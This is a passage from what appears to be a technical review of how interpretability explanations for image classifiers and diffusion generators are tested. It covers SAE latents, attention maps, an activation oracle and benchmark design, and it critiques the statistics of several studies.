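| COCO model, bird photographs | "bird", "animal" | 0.029 | 3.83 | 2.59 |
| User's list, bird photographs | Species, colors and parts of birds | 0.077 | 3.32 | 4.30 |

Names such as "pool table" show how a probe dataset can distort an explanation. The unit given that name responded to pool tables in the ADE20K scenes, with an IoU of 0.328, far above the average. But the network's training data contained no pool tables, and the name doesn't explain how the unit responds to a photograph of a bird. La Rosa and Gilpin call such names hallucinations of the probed model.

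By contrast, "bird" is correct for nearly every photograph in CUB, so it doesn't help tell the units apart. Participants still rated these explanations highest for matching the regions, probably because non-experts find it hard to object to "bird".

The IoU column needs some caution because each row uses different masks. A value of 0.077 measures how much the unit's activations overlap with the region that CAT-Seg labels as, for example, a yellow wing. CAT-Seg could mislabel the wing in the same places as the unit, which would raise the IoU. The relevance ratings are better evidence for the open list, although high ratings were to be expected because La Rosa and Gilpin had tailored that list to birds and refined it.

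They also compared the open method's explanations with those from human masks on ADE20K scenes, using the same concepts for both. For the strongest activations, the two sets shared only 56% of their labels. Some differences came from errors, such as CAT-Seg labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines. Others came from equally reasonable word choices. One unit was labelled "cdplayer" using the human masks and "videoplayer" using CAT-Seg, probably for the same kind of device.

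La Rosa and Gilpin tried to use WordNet, a database that links words to broader terms, to merge such labels, but it couldn't unify pairs such as "cushion" and "pillow". If only the human label counts as correct, the scorer has to mark "videoplayer" as a mistake, just like "arcade machine".

### Scoring answers that have no single right label

Scoring is harder with an open vocabulary because "sofa", "couch" and "seating" can all describe one object, while "armchair" is wrong but much closer than "lamp".

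Kassab, Morin and colleagues (2025), in *OpenLex3D*, built a benchmark that grades answers instead of marking them right or wrong. It evaluates systems that build a 3D map of a room and attach open-vocabulary features to its objects. It doesn't test explanations, but the same grades could apply to the name of a unit or a region. Take a pillow with a picture of a tree on it:

| Category | What it covers | Possible answer for the pillow |
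|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Any equally valid name | "Cushion" |
| Depiction | Something shown on the object | "Tree" |
| Visually similar | Something easily confused with it | "Folded blanket" |
| Clutter | A nearby object | "Bed" |

An answer that fits none of these categories is incorrect. The categories help to diagnose errors. Many answers in the clutter category suggest that the system merges neighbouring objects, and many in the visually similar category suggest that its features are too coarse.

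Four people labelled each object in 23 indoor scenes, giving an average of 11 labels per object. The systems choose from all the labels collected for a dataset, a list of 1,000 to 3,000 words. Earlier tests used lists as short as 20 classes, which exclude most of the wrong answers a system would otherwise give.

One of the benchmark's measures scores each point in the room by the best category among the system's five highest-ranked words. If the five words for a point on the pillow are "lamp", "bed", "tree", "cushion" and "door", the point counts as a synonym because of "cushion", even though "lamp" ranked first.

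The other measure looks at the whole ranking. An object with two synonyms should have them in places 1 and 2, and each synonym loses credit in proportion to how far below those places it falls. On a list of 1,000 words, a synonym in place 52 gets

$$1-\frac{52-2}{1000-2}\approx 0.95$$

This is very lenient, since no user would read down to the 52nd word. The best systems score between 0.84 and 0.88 on average, which is less impressive than it sounds because a synonym ranked about 140th would score 0.86.

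The two measures can also rank versions of the same system differently. ConceptGraphs, one of the systems, can describe objects either with CLIP features or with short texts written by GPT. On all three datasets, more points had a synonym among the top five words with GPT (0.43 instead of 0.26 on ScanNet++), but the average ranking score was higher with CLIP (0.80 instead of 0.66 on ScanNet++). Which version is better depends on whether someone needs one good name or a sensible order for the whole list.

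The grades replace one disputed label with several, but people still have to decide which category each label belongs in. One of the benchmark's examples classes "blanket" as only visually similar to a duvet, though some people might use the words interchangeably. If annotators put the same word in two categories, Kassab and colleagues assign it to the less precise one. If annotators disagree strongly about what an object is, the object stays in the benchmark, flagged as ambiguous. A valid name that none of the four annotators thought of counts as incorrect if it is on the list because of another object. The labels also leave out materials, colors, uses and many small parts such as cupboard handles, although a unit in a network might respond to any of these.

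These grades are also a problem for explanations because they measure only plausibility. Suppose someone names a unit in the boat classifier "water". Grading against the boat in the photograph would count "water" as clutter and "ship" as a synonym, even though "water" may accurately name what the unit detects.

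## What explanations of image generators have been tested on

Explanations of image generators can be harder to score because the model may not draw everything in the prompt. If a requested zebra is missing from the picture, no part of the picture is a correct answer for "zebra". The tester therefore has to look at every picture, or run a segmentation model on it, before scoring an explanation.

The computation also runs over many steps. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often applies the same network 50 times to produce one picture, and the rough layout appears before the details. An explanation can therefore cover when a word or component affected the picture, as well as where.

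Explanations of image generators are easy to test by intervening. The tester can generate a picture, change one internal component, and generate it again from the same starting noise. If a latent stands for "red", increasing it on a dress should turn the dress red. This test needs no drawn outline. A successful test shows that the latent can cause the change, but not that the model relies on it when someone types "red dress". A large enough increase might change the picture in a way that never happens in normal use.

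The input a generator accepts also affects what these tests can establish. Researchers have run the tests on toy models of colored shapes, models that accept only a class label, models of faces, and models that accept any prompt.

### Small worlds of shapes and colors

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models on 5,000 images, each showing a single circle or triangle that is red or blue and large or small. The models receive three binary digits, one for each property, instead of a text prompt, so a text encoder can't cause their mistakes.

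Okawa and colleagues made the training data, so they knew which combinations it left out. In the main experiment, they trained the model only on the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. Of the four remaining combinations, three differ from the nearest training example in one property, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

Simple classifiers judged the shape, color and size of each generated picture, and Okawa and colleagues multiplied the three probabilities to get a score. The model began to use the right color for combinations one change away from those in the training data around the 20th pass through that data. It learned to draw the small blue triangle only around the 40th pass, and the improvement was quite sudden.

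They explain the suddenness with a toy calculation. Suppose a task needs $n$ skills, and the model learns each one with probability $p$ at every step, independently of the others. The probability that it has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P=\left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With $p=0.1$, the model has a 65% chance of having a given skill after 10 steps, but only a 28% chance of having all three. In the trained model, color was the limiting skill.

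In another experiment, the training images showed one value of one property only on small triangles. The model then drew small triangles where it should have drawn small circles, and further training with a missing combination didn't fix this. Researchers couldn't trace a mistake to its source this confidently if the training data were photographs scraped from the internet, because nobody knows every combination those photographs contain.

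These experiments explain a model's behavior by its training data. They don't test attribution maps or named latents, although a model with fully known training data would suit such a test. They are also a weak test of binding, because each picture contains a single shape. The model can fail to combine "red" with "circle", but it can't give the circle's color to another shape. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, and warn against applying their conclusions directly to large generators.

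### One label from a list of 1,000

DiT-XL/2 is a diffusion transformer that generates photorealistic images from ImageNet's 1,000 class labels. Users can give it only one label, without adding an adjective or a second noun, so they can't request a red cube beside a blue ball. Tests on DiT-XL/2 therefore can't show whether an explanation handles binding, which is how a model matches attributes to objects. Researchers can still test claims about where and when the label affects the image.

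Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, studied the timing. They wanted each SAE latent to follow one feature through the whole denoising process, so they trained the SAE on the sequence of activations at each position in the image. Much of what a layer holds at one step is still there at the next, and an ordinary SAE would spend its latents on this inherited content. Their version, ReSAE, predicts each activation from the previous one with a linear formula and keeps only the remainder:

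$$r_i=a_i-(W_i\,a_{i-1}+b_i)$$

For example, with $W=0.9$ and $b=0$, a single number might go through the values 4, 3.6, 5.24 and 4.716. The remainders after the first value are 0, 2 and 0. The raw values are all large, but the remainder of 2 shows that something new arrived at the third value.

Yeung and colleagues tested ReSAE on DiT-XL/2 by changing the class label at one of three known steps during generation. A simple classifier then predicted when the switch happened from the resulting change in the latents. The test used 500 pairs of classes, giving 1,500 examples, and chance accuracy was 1/3. Using only the five most informative latents, the classifier was right 62% of the time with ReSAE and 54% with a comparison SAE that uses the same latents at every step. Using all latents, it was right 80% of the time with ReSAE and 51% with the comparison SAE.

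However, the classifier can usually predict the timing of the switch from the size of the change alone, because an early switch changes the picture more than a late one. Using only the size, it was right 90% of the time with the comparison SAE and about 85% with ReSAE, better than it did with the latents. When Yeung and colleagues removed the size information, ReSAE kept its lead with all latents but lost its lead with five. They had chosen the five-latent comparison in advance as their main test, so the evidence on this model is weaker than it looks from the first figures.

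### Faces

With datasets of faces, researchers can compare synthetic images with photographs while keeping the layout almost the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Diffusion Models* (Roy, 2025) compares 2,000 computer-generated faces, which have controlled attributes such as glasses and hair color, with 2,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The diffusion model has 262 million parameters, works at 64 by 64 pixels and takes no prompt.

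Roy looked for circuits, groups of components that together carry out one part of the computation. The paper measures their complexity by multiplying the standard deviation, range and sparsity of a layer's activations. Its abstract reports that the model processes the two kinds of face in fundamentally different ways, with measurably higher complexity for photographs.

Roy's results don't show a consistent difference in complexity between photographs and synthetic faces. The ratio of the complexity for photographs to that for synthetic faces was 1.08 at one denoising step and 0.97 at another, so the direction of the difference changed. When Roy repeated the training with five random seeds, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.15, with a mean of 1.01 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.10. Roy acknowledges in the discussion that the difference is not robust across seeds, but still presents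 it as a finding in the abstract and conclusion.

The reported effect sizes are also hard to reconcile with the averages. Mean complexity was 0.114 ± 0.007 for synthetic faces and 0.116 ± 0.008 for photographs. If the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, dividing the difference of 0.002 by their average of 0.0075 gives an effect size of about 0.27, but the paper reports 0.80. For attention entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, the same calculation gives 0.03, but the paper reports 0.60.

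Roy also removed groups of layers and measured how much the model's error grew. The increase ranged from 24% for the early encoder layers to 154% for the middle layers (the abstract gives 25.6% to 128.3%). This is evidence that the model needs its middle layers, but it doesn't show what they do. The paper also labels individual attention heads with functions such as "edge detection" and "texture analysis", based largely on their entropy. Roy notes that removing single heads was beyond the scope of the study, so these labels were not tested directly.

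So the study provides no reliable evidence that the model handles synthetic faces differently from photographs, but it doesn't show that the model handles them the same way either. The confidence interval allows a difference of 10% in either direction, and two networks could work quite differently and still get the same complexity score.

Okawa and colleagues also tried their experiment on CelebA, with gender, smiling and hair color as the three properties. The model again tended to learn combinations close to the training examples first, but it learned one unseen combination before the combinations it had trained on. They attribute this to the larger number of women in the data. The frequency of each attribute is harder to control in natural images, so its influence is hard to separate from the effect they wanted to measure.

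### Moving features from one picture to another

Of these models, only text-to-image models could fail at binding in the ordinary sense, because a free-form prompt can describe several objects and how they relate. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran 1.5 million prompts through SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four denoising steps, and trained a separate SAE for each of the four blocks that affected the picture most. Their best SAEs have 5,120 latents, of which 160 are active at any position.

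They also built a test called RIEBench. It starts with two prompts that differ in one visual aspect, such as a pig in one and a bunny in the other. SDXL Turbo draws both from the same noise, and a segmentation model marks the two animals. The tester then ranks each latent by

$$\gamma=\frac{s^{\text{src}}}{\sum s^{\text{src}}}-\frac{s^{\text{tgt}}}{\sum s^{\text{tgt}}}$$

where $s^{\text{src}}$ and $s^{\text{tgt}}$ are the latent's average activations on the animal in the source and the target picture, and the sums run over all latents. A latent that supplies 6% of the activation on the source animal and 1% on the target animal scores 0.05. The tester generates the target picture again, adding the source's top latents and subtracting some of the target's own. If the latents stand for what makes the source animal look the way it does, the new picture should move towards it while everything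 else stays the same.

CLIP similarity measures how well the new picture fits the source prompt, and LPIPS measures how different it looks from the original target picture. A good method raises CLIP similarity a lot while keeping LPIPS low. On eight of the nine kinds of edit, the SAE latents did better than individual neurons or copying the whole activation from one picture to the other. The exception was deleting an object. In the paper's example of this failure, the object moved to another place.

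Copying the whole activation also worked very well, and the more latents Surkov and colleagues transferred, the closer their results came to those of copying. The main benefit of the SAE is therefore finer control over how much to transfer. Most of the latents selected for edits to color, material, background and style came from one block, and most of those for edits to objects came from another.

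RIEBench contains 296 pairs of prompts, with 20 to 47 for each kind of edit. Surkov and colleagues checked the pictures by eye and kept only pairs in which both pictures showed the relevant features and the masks fitted. This is reasonable, because an animal's features can't be moved if the animal isn't in the picture, but it restricts the test to prompts that the model follows. A score on RIEBench therefore doesn't help a user who wants to know why the model left out a zebra that the prompt asked for.

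The measures are also too coarse to test whether an attribute is bound to the right object. CLIP similarity compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, so if an edit meant for a car turned the house behind it red, the similarity to "a red car" might still rise.

### When a new prompt takes effect

Yeung and colleagues reused the RIEBench prompts to test ReSAE on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They started generating each picture from one prompt in a pair and switched to the other at one of four known steps. They dropped six pairs because the object's mask was empty on the layer's 8-by-8 grid, which left 290 pairs and 1,160 examples.

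The classifier identified the step 45% of the time with ReSAE and 31% with an ordinary SAE trained on the same sequences, where chance is 25%. Unlike on DiT-XL/2, removing the size of the change made the result clearer, with ReSAE rising to 54% and the ordinary SAE falling to 27%. The identity of the latents that changed therefore carried information about the timing.

Yeung and colleagues also tried to estimate the timing of the prompt switch without a classifier. Each latent has a profile that shows the steps at which it adds something new. They added up the profiles of the five latents that had changed most and took the first step at which the total reached half of its peak. This gave the right step in 60% of the examples with ReSAE and 25% with the ordinary SAE, which assigned nearly every switch to the earliest possible step. In a control that used the second prompt from the beginning,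 ReSAE correctly placed the change at the earliest step in 260 of 290 cases.

A separate SAE for each step was more accurate than ReSAE, identifying the switch 63% of the time, but its latents can't be used to track a feature from one step to the next. ReSAE also rebuilt the original activations less accurately than the ordinary SAE, explaining 47% of their variance instead of 58%, though it did better on the remainders, with 31% instead of 18%. Choosing an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations, which is the usual training goal, would therefore have favored the ordinary SAE, even though it couldn't detect when the prompt changed.

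The latents could be used to tell when something changed, but not what changed. Yeung and colleagues tried to predict the kind of edit from five latents and got an AUROC of 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Late switches also made little visible difference. At the 90th percentile, the LPIPS in the edited region was 0.63 for the earliest switch and 0.04 for the latest.

ReSAE also did not clearly improve control over the picture. Adding its features to push the first picture towards the second prompt raised CLIP similarity by 0.34 at a fixed amount of distortion. Adding the raw difference in activations, without any SAE, raised it by 0.32, and the uncertainty on each figure was much larger than the 0.02 gap between them.

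### Finding a latent from a text query

Surkov and colleagues needed a picture of the desired result to choose their latents. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a text query to choose a single latent. For each latent, it collects the 64 image patches that activate the latent most, each from a different picture. It converts the patches into vectors with SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder, and averages the vectors, giving more weight to patches with higher activation. For a query such as "red dress", it selects the latent whose average is closest to the query's vector.

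This direct method can go wrong by selecting a latent for dresses of any color. The contrastive method therefore subtracts what the query shares with a plainer one:

$$r=\nu\big(t(\text{red dress})-t(\text{dress})\big)$$

Here $t$ is the SigLIP 2 vector of a phrase and $\nu$ rescales the result to length 1. To edit a picture, D-Scope adds the selected latent's direction to the patches on the dress at every denoising step. The tester must then compare the result with the unedited picture because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a latent that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily produce it.

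One study trained 150 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, two diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. Its benchmark has 1,000 cases, with 100 target concepts in ten contexts each. The concepts cover colors, materials, patterns, and local details of appearance or shape. Some prompts don't specify the target attribute, while others specify a conflicting one, such as a blue dress when the target is "red dress".

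The contrastive method improved the target region more than the direct method in every configuration tested, but it didn't consistently preserve the rest of the picture better. At best, a single latent achieved 86% of the improvement of Oracle Dense, a comparison method that had access to the activations of a picture showing the desired result.

Two choices make these figures look better than a user could expect. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for every case and kept the best, whereas a user would have to pick one without knowing the score. The strength matters, because in one of their examples, doubling it did not improve the dress further but nearly doubled the change elsewhere. SigLIP 2 also both selects the latent and scores the result. If it confuses two materials, it might select the wrong latent and then give the wrong picture a high score. A different encoder, or people,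 could score the results to rule this out.

The tester also supplies a mask around the dress, so that the edit is applied to the dress and not, for example, to a hat the woman is wearing. A high score shows that the latent can make a chosen region red, but not how the generator connects "red" to "dress" when both words are in a prompt.

### Concepts that generators omit or exaggerate

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked only at the pictures that generators produce. They took real images with captions and had four models (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw a new picture for each caption. They then ran both sets through DINOv2 and an SAE with 32,000 latents, and compared how strongly each latent responded:

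$$\delta=\sigma(\text{mean for generated images}-\text{mean for real images}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A value of 0.5 means no difference. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept suppressed if $\delta$ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. If a latent's mean activation is 3 for real images and 0.5 for generated ones, $\delta$ is 0.08, so the concept counts as suppressed. Their examples of suppressed concepts include bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and their examples of exaggerated ones include palm trees and wooden background textures.

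This test is the most open of the group because nobody has to list the concepts in advance. A tester writing such a list would probably not think to include white space on documents.

However, the method attributes every difference between the two sets to the generator, including differences that come from the captions. If a photograph shows a bird feeder in a garden but its caption mentions only the garden, a model that draws a garden without a bird feeder has followed the caption correctly. Limiting the comparison to captions that name the concept could separate the two causes.

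The formula also responds to absolute differences, so it can miss a concept that disappears. If a latent's mean activation falls from 1 to 0, $\delta$ is 0.27 and the method doesn't flag it. Since Bohacek and colleagues treat each generator as a black box, their results describe what the models draw but don't explain why. Researchers could use these results to decide which concepts to look for inside a generator, as a first step towards an explanation.

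### Choosing attention heads

DAAM averages a word's attention maps over all heads, although some heads respond more to particular kinds of concept than others. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) averaged the maps from only the 30 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 heads that respond most to animals. They tested this on 100 pictures, ten of each of ten animals, generated from prompts such as "photo of a monkey". The masks came from a segmentation model.

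The selected heads reached an mIoU of 0.777, compared with 0.754 for all heads. The 30 heads least related to animals scored 0.617 at the same threshold, so the choice of heads matters. But Park and colleagues used the same 100 pictures to choose the number 30. The best score at any threshold was 0.744 with 20 heads, which is below DAAM's, and 0.767 with 40 heads.

Every picture in this test has one requested animal, so a map that ignores the query could do just as well. In a single, more interesting example, the model drew both a live mouse and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". The heads for animals marked the live mouse, the heads for electronics marked the device, and DAAM's map for "mouse" covered both. This suggests that different heads responded to different senses of the word. One could test whether those heads caused the mistake by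 disabling the animal heads and checking whether the live mouse disappears.

### When the meaning leaves the word's token

Maps like DAAM's use the attention between image patches and a word's own token. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* that this attention can be the wrong place to look in Qwen-Image, a recent text-to-image model. Its text encoder is built on a chat model, so it wraps each prompt in a chat template. The same five template tokens remain after every prompt, including one that marks the end of the user's turn.

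For the prompt "An apple", an average of 23% of the image patches' attention went to the five template tokens and 2% to the two prompt tokens. The rest went to other patches. Across 553 short prompts from the GenEval benchmark, the template tokens received 76% of the attention that went to text. Their share fell to 29% for long prompts of about 82 tokens, but a template token still received about seven times as much attention as a prompt token.

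A token can attract attention without affecting the picture, so Li and colleagues also replaced the template tokens with an average over 100 other prompts before the image model received them. The pictures hardly changed, with a median similarity of 0.99 to the originals, so these tokens contain very little information about the prompt when the image model receives them.

The template tokens acquire their content inside the image model. In the first block, the image patches take up the meaning of the prompt. In the second, the template tokens pick up the object's identity from the patches, and later blocks rely mainly on these tokens to maintain it. When Li and colleagues removed the quarter of all attention heads that attended most to the words of the prompt late in denoising, accuracy on GenEval fell by only 1.4 points.

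In such a model, a map for "apple" averaged over all blocks and steps would mostly show attention that has little effect on the picture. It might still outline the apple well, because patches of the apple can match the word "apple" whether or not the model uses that match. The map would then be plausible but not faithful, and comparing it with a mask would not reveal this. A map from the first block should be more faithful, because that is where information from the words enters the image.

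Switching to the template tokens wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If a prompt names two objects, the same five tokens may carry information about both, and a map of their attention wouldn't separate the two.

The finding doesn't apply directly to the tests of DAAM on Stable Diffusion or of ConceptAttention on Flux, because those models' text encoders don't use chat templates. But Li and colleagues mention other work on tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, so word maps for those models may need a similar check.

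### How narrow the tests are

The table lists what each study used. "Objects" means the objects that the input asks for or that the test targets.

| Study | Model | Images and prompts | Objects | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues | Small diffusion models | 5,000 training images, eight possible codes | One shape | Shape, color and size all correct | Hardest combination learned around pass 40, nearer ones from about pass 20 |
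| Yeung and colleagues, labels | DiT-XL/2 | 500 pairs of labels, 1,500 examples | One class | Finding when the label changed | 62% against 54% with five latents (chance 33%) |
| Roy | 262-million-parameter model | 2,000 synthetic faces, 2,000 photographs, no prompts | One face | Ratio of complexity | 1.01 ± 0.11 |
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | 296 pairs of prompts | Varies, one aspect edited | CLIP similarity for a given LPIPS | SAE ahead on eight of nine kinds of edit |
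| Yeung and colleagues, prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 290 pairs of prompts, 1,160 examples | Varies, one aspect edited | Finding when the prompt changed | 45% against 31% (chance 25%) |
| Xu and colleagues | SANA-Sprint, Nitro-1-PixArt, SANA | 1,000 cases | One masked target | SigLIP 2 gain in the target region | Up to 86% of Oracle Dense |
| Bohacek and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt, Kandinsky | Captions of real images | As in the captions | Latent activation, generated against real | Bird feeders suppressed, palm trees exaggerated |
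| Park and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ten prompts, 100 images | One animal | mIoU | 0.777 against 0.754 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen-Image | 553 short prompts, 1,065 long ones, 1,000 in Chinese | Varies | Template tokens' share of attention to text | 76%, 29% and 36% |

Several of these studies use models that accept any prompt, but they score explanations on one object or one change at a time. D-Scope comes closest to testing binding, which is whether the model gives each attribute to the right object. It measures changes outside a mask, so it would detect red spreading from a dress to a hat, but the tester has to mark beforehand where the red belongs.

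Two of the papers name narrow data as a limitation. Park and colleagues write that they focused on animals "for experimental convenience" and call a broader range of concepts a critical next step. Roy notes that faces share a consistent spatial layout, and expects that circuits might be organized quite differently for landscapes, varied objects or abstract art. Roy adds that the clean specialization of attention heads may be partly due to the model's small size.

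Other papers describe limits of the model or method rather than of the images. Surkov and colleagues say that SDXL Turbo was convenient to analyze because it is compact and needs few steps, and they suggest trying larger models with other designs. Yeung and colleagues note that they trained one SAE per variant, studied one layer of each generator, and used one denoising schedule. They also say that the meaning and causal role of their latents remain open.

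## A harder test for explanations of image generators

A harder test would use prompts that describe several objects and keep the pictures in which the generator made a mistake, since those are often the ones people want explained. The closest existing test is in Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, which allows any question about a picture.

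### The activation oracle

Yamamoto and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about a picture while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is still generating it. They call it the Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO). DAO receives the question and the generator's activations at one denoising step, but not the prompt or the picture. The activations consist of 1,024 vectors laid out like the image, which a small network condenses into 64 vectors for the language model, Llama 3.1 8B. DAO has separate versions for steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 denoising steps.

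The training data contained about 2.5 million question-answer pairs about 500,000 pictures, one per prompt. Of the five questions about each picture, two were about content that the prompt specified and three were about content that it left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, one of the open questions was about the color of the letter, which was dark green in the picture.

The test used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions about prompted content and 3,000 about unprompted content. The table shows the share of correct answers at step 6, when the picture is still blurred.

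| Input besides the question | Prompted content | Unprompted content |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Activations shuffled between questions | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| The blurred picture (a vision-language model) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| The right activations (DAO) | 55.3% | 66.6% |

Without any activations, DAO correctly answered more than a third of the questions about unprompted content. Using the right activations instead of shuffled ones raised its score by 29 points for unprompted content and 33 points for prompted content.

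The result for prompted content is less useful than it looks, because a language model that saw only the prompt answered roughly 80–90% of those questions correctly. The questions about unprompted content provide better evidence. On those, DAO beat both that language model and a vision-language model given the prompt and the blurred picture.

Yamamoto and colleagues also used DAO to steer the generator, adjusting a small set of added weights until DAO gave a desired answer, such as "pencil" to a question about the medium. A method can easily succeed at this by replacing the whole picture, so they compared methods at fixed limits on DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look. At the strictest limit, 0.3, steering with DAO succeeded in 40.6% of cases. Concept Sliders, which learns an edit from a pair of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph", succeeded in 16.8%.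 At a limit of 0.5, the rates were much closer, at 81.2% for DAO and 75.8% for Concept Sliders.

These rates are averages over eight attributes with 32 prompts each. The gap at the strictest limit is too large to be chance, but the results for single attributes are less certain. For golden-hour lighting, DAO leads by 14 successful pictures to 11. Yamamoto and colleagues also chose the strength of each edit on the same 32 prompts, which probably inflates the rates for all the methods.

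### What the oracle's test leaves out

All eight steering attributes, such as pencil sketch, sepia and rain, apply to the whole picture. In another experiment, Yamamoto and colleagues tried to turn a red door blue by adjusting only the eight generator components that DAO had linked to the door's color. This worked in 33% of pictures, compared with 24.5% for eight components linked to the picture's main subject and 9.5% for random ones. But the judge only checked whether the door was blue, so a picture whose walls had also turned blue would have counted as a success.

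The judge was GPT-5.6 Luna, a vision-language model that also wrote the questions and the reference answers. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the test at step 6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, whose scores appear in the table. The two judges agreed on more than 90% of DAO's answers. But both compared DAO's answer with the reference answer without looking at the picture, so if Luna had misread the picture when writing the reference, both would have repeated the mistake. Yamamoto and colleagues acknowledge that no people checked the judgments.

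The questions about prompted content also leave out the generator's mistakes. If a prompt asked for three apples and the picture showed two, Luna had instructions not to ask about the number of apples. An oracle that only recovered the prompt from the activations could therefore answer every question in this half of the test correctly. Luna wrote a question about something absent for only 3% of the pictures, so the scores are little evidence of whether DAO would report things that aren't in the picture.

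Finally, the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, and Yamamoto and colleagues describe removing only exact duplicates. A test prompt about a dog lying on a sofa could have had thousands of similar prompts in the training data. They also discuss a parallel study by Dahary and colleagues, which is narrower still because all of its questions concern pictures of a single person.

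### Prompts with several objects

A harder test should start with prompts that describe several objects whose attributes or positions can be swapped, such as "a black dog to the left of a white cat". Swapping the colors, the positions or both gives three more prompts with the same animals and colors. As with the red cube and the blue ball, an explanation that only identifies which animals and colors the prompt mentions will be the same for all four.

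Testers can take many of the prompts from existing benchmarks for image generators. *GenEval* (2023) is one of the most widely used. *Synthetic Curriculum Reinforces Compositional Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes its prompts as covering single objects, pairs of objects, colors, counts, positions and which attributes belong to which objects. T2I-CompBench++, which *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) uses alongside GenEval, adds shapes, textures, positions in depth and non-spatial relations. Kamath, Chang and colleagues' *GenEval 2* (2025) sorts prompts by how many basic elements they contain. According to *UniEvo-VL* (2026), it has 100 prompts for each number of elements from 3 to 10.

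Other benchmarks help find prompts that generators get wrong. In *DynEval*, Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) ran 36 generators on 1,000 prompts from 42 categories. Even the best generators had trouble counting several objects and drawing objects at unusual relative sizes. They also did worse on people and animals than on landmarks, food and vehicles. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) describes FineGRAIN, which lists 27 types of failure.

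Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues' *ImagenWorld* (2026) covers subjects that the other benchmarks mostly neglect, such as screenshots and information graphics, which were among the hardest for the 14 models tested. Only one of its six tasks starts from text alone, so 600 of its 3,600 entries are usable as prompts for a test of this kind.

### Checking what the generator drew

Ignoring objects that the generator left out can distort the scores considerably. Suppose a prompt asks for a giraffe and a zebra, and the zebra appears in 60 of 100 pictures. A method outlines the zebra correctly in 54 of those 60 and returns an empty map for the other 40. If the tester assumes that every picture contains a zebra, the method scores 54%, even though it found 90% of the zebras and correctly returned an empty map for every picture without one.

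Benchmarks already contain tools for this check. GenEval runs an object detector on each picture, while *TIFA* (2023) has a model answer questions about it, with 25,000 prepared questions for 4,000 prompts. Neither tool is reliable enough to use alone. Detectors can fail on artistic styles that were rare in their training data, as Marjit and colleagues point out. They found a rank correlation of only 0.48 between GenEval's scores and human ratings on GenEval's own data. (The ratings cover the whole picture, so a detector may do better at the simpler task of finding a zebra.)

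These tools also go out of date. Kamath and colleagues found that GenEval agreed well with human judgments when it came out, but that its error had since grown to as much as 17.7% for current generators.

ImagenWorld's human annotation is a better example to follow for this step. A language model listed the objects that each picture should contain, and annotators marked the ones that were missing, wrong or distorted. Three people rated each picture. For a test of explanations, annotators should also record the properties the prompt asked for, since a generator can draw both animals but swap their colors.

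### Present, similar and unrelated words

For the prompt with the dog and the cat, the tester should request maps for "dog", for an absent but similar animal, such as "fox", and for something unrelated, such as "piano". Testing the similar word reveals an error that the other two tests miss. The table shows how well four imaginary maps would overlap with the dog, assuming that the two animals are the same size and the outlines are perfect.

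| What the method marks | "dog" | "fox" | "piano" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object, for any word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Every animal, for any animal word | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The dog, for any word similar to "dog" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the named object | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without "fox", the last two methods would get the same scores. The tester should use one fixed threshold for all words, unlike DAAM, so that the maps for "fox" and "piano" can be empty.

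This control is easier to interpret for a generator than for CLIP, where the dog's fur might have raised the score for the absent word. The generator's prompt didn't include "fox", so the word can't have influenced the picture, whichever regions its map highlights.

Prompt words whose objects are missing from the picture need a separate score. If the generator drew only a giraffe, the word "zebra" may still have affected the giraffe's coat, so a map for "zebra" that marks the coat could be right. An intervention can test this, but comparing the map with an outline can't.

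For explanations in words, like DAO's, the equivalent is to ask about present and absent objects equally often. Otherwise, an oracle that answers "yes" to every "Is there a ...?" question will seem to do well.

### Baselines that should fail

A method that explains a trained generator should give different results for an untrained one. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this kind of check in 2018. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, the tester replaces the model's weights with random values, all at once or layer by layer, and compares the method's maps before and after. The tester can also retrain the model on data with shuffled labels. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, which highlights details of the input, failed the random-weights check. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change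 with the weights and still be wrong.

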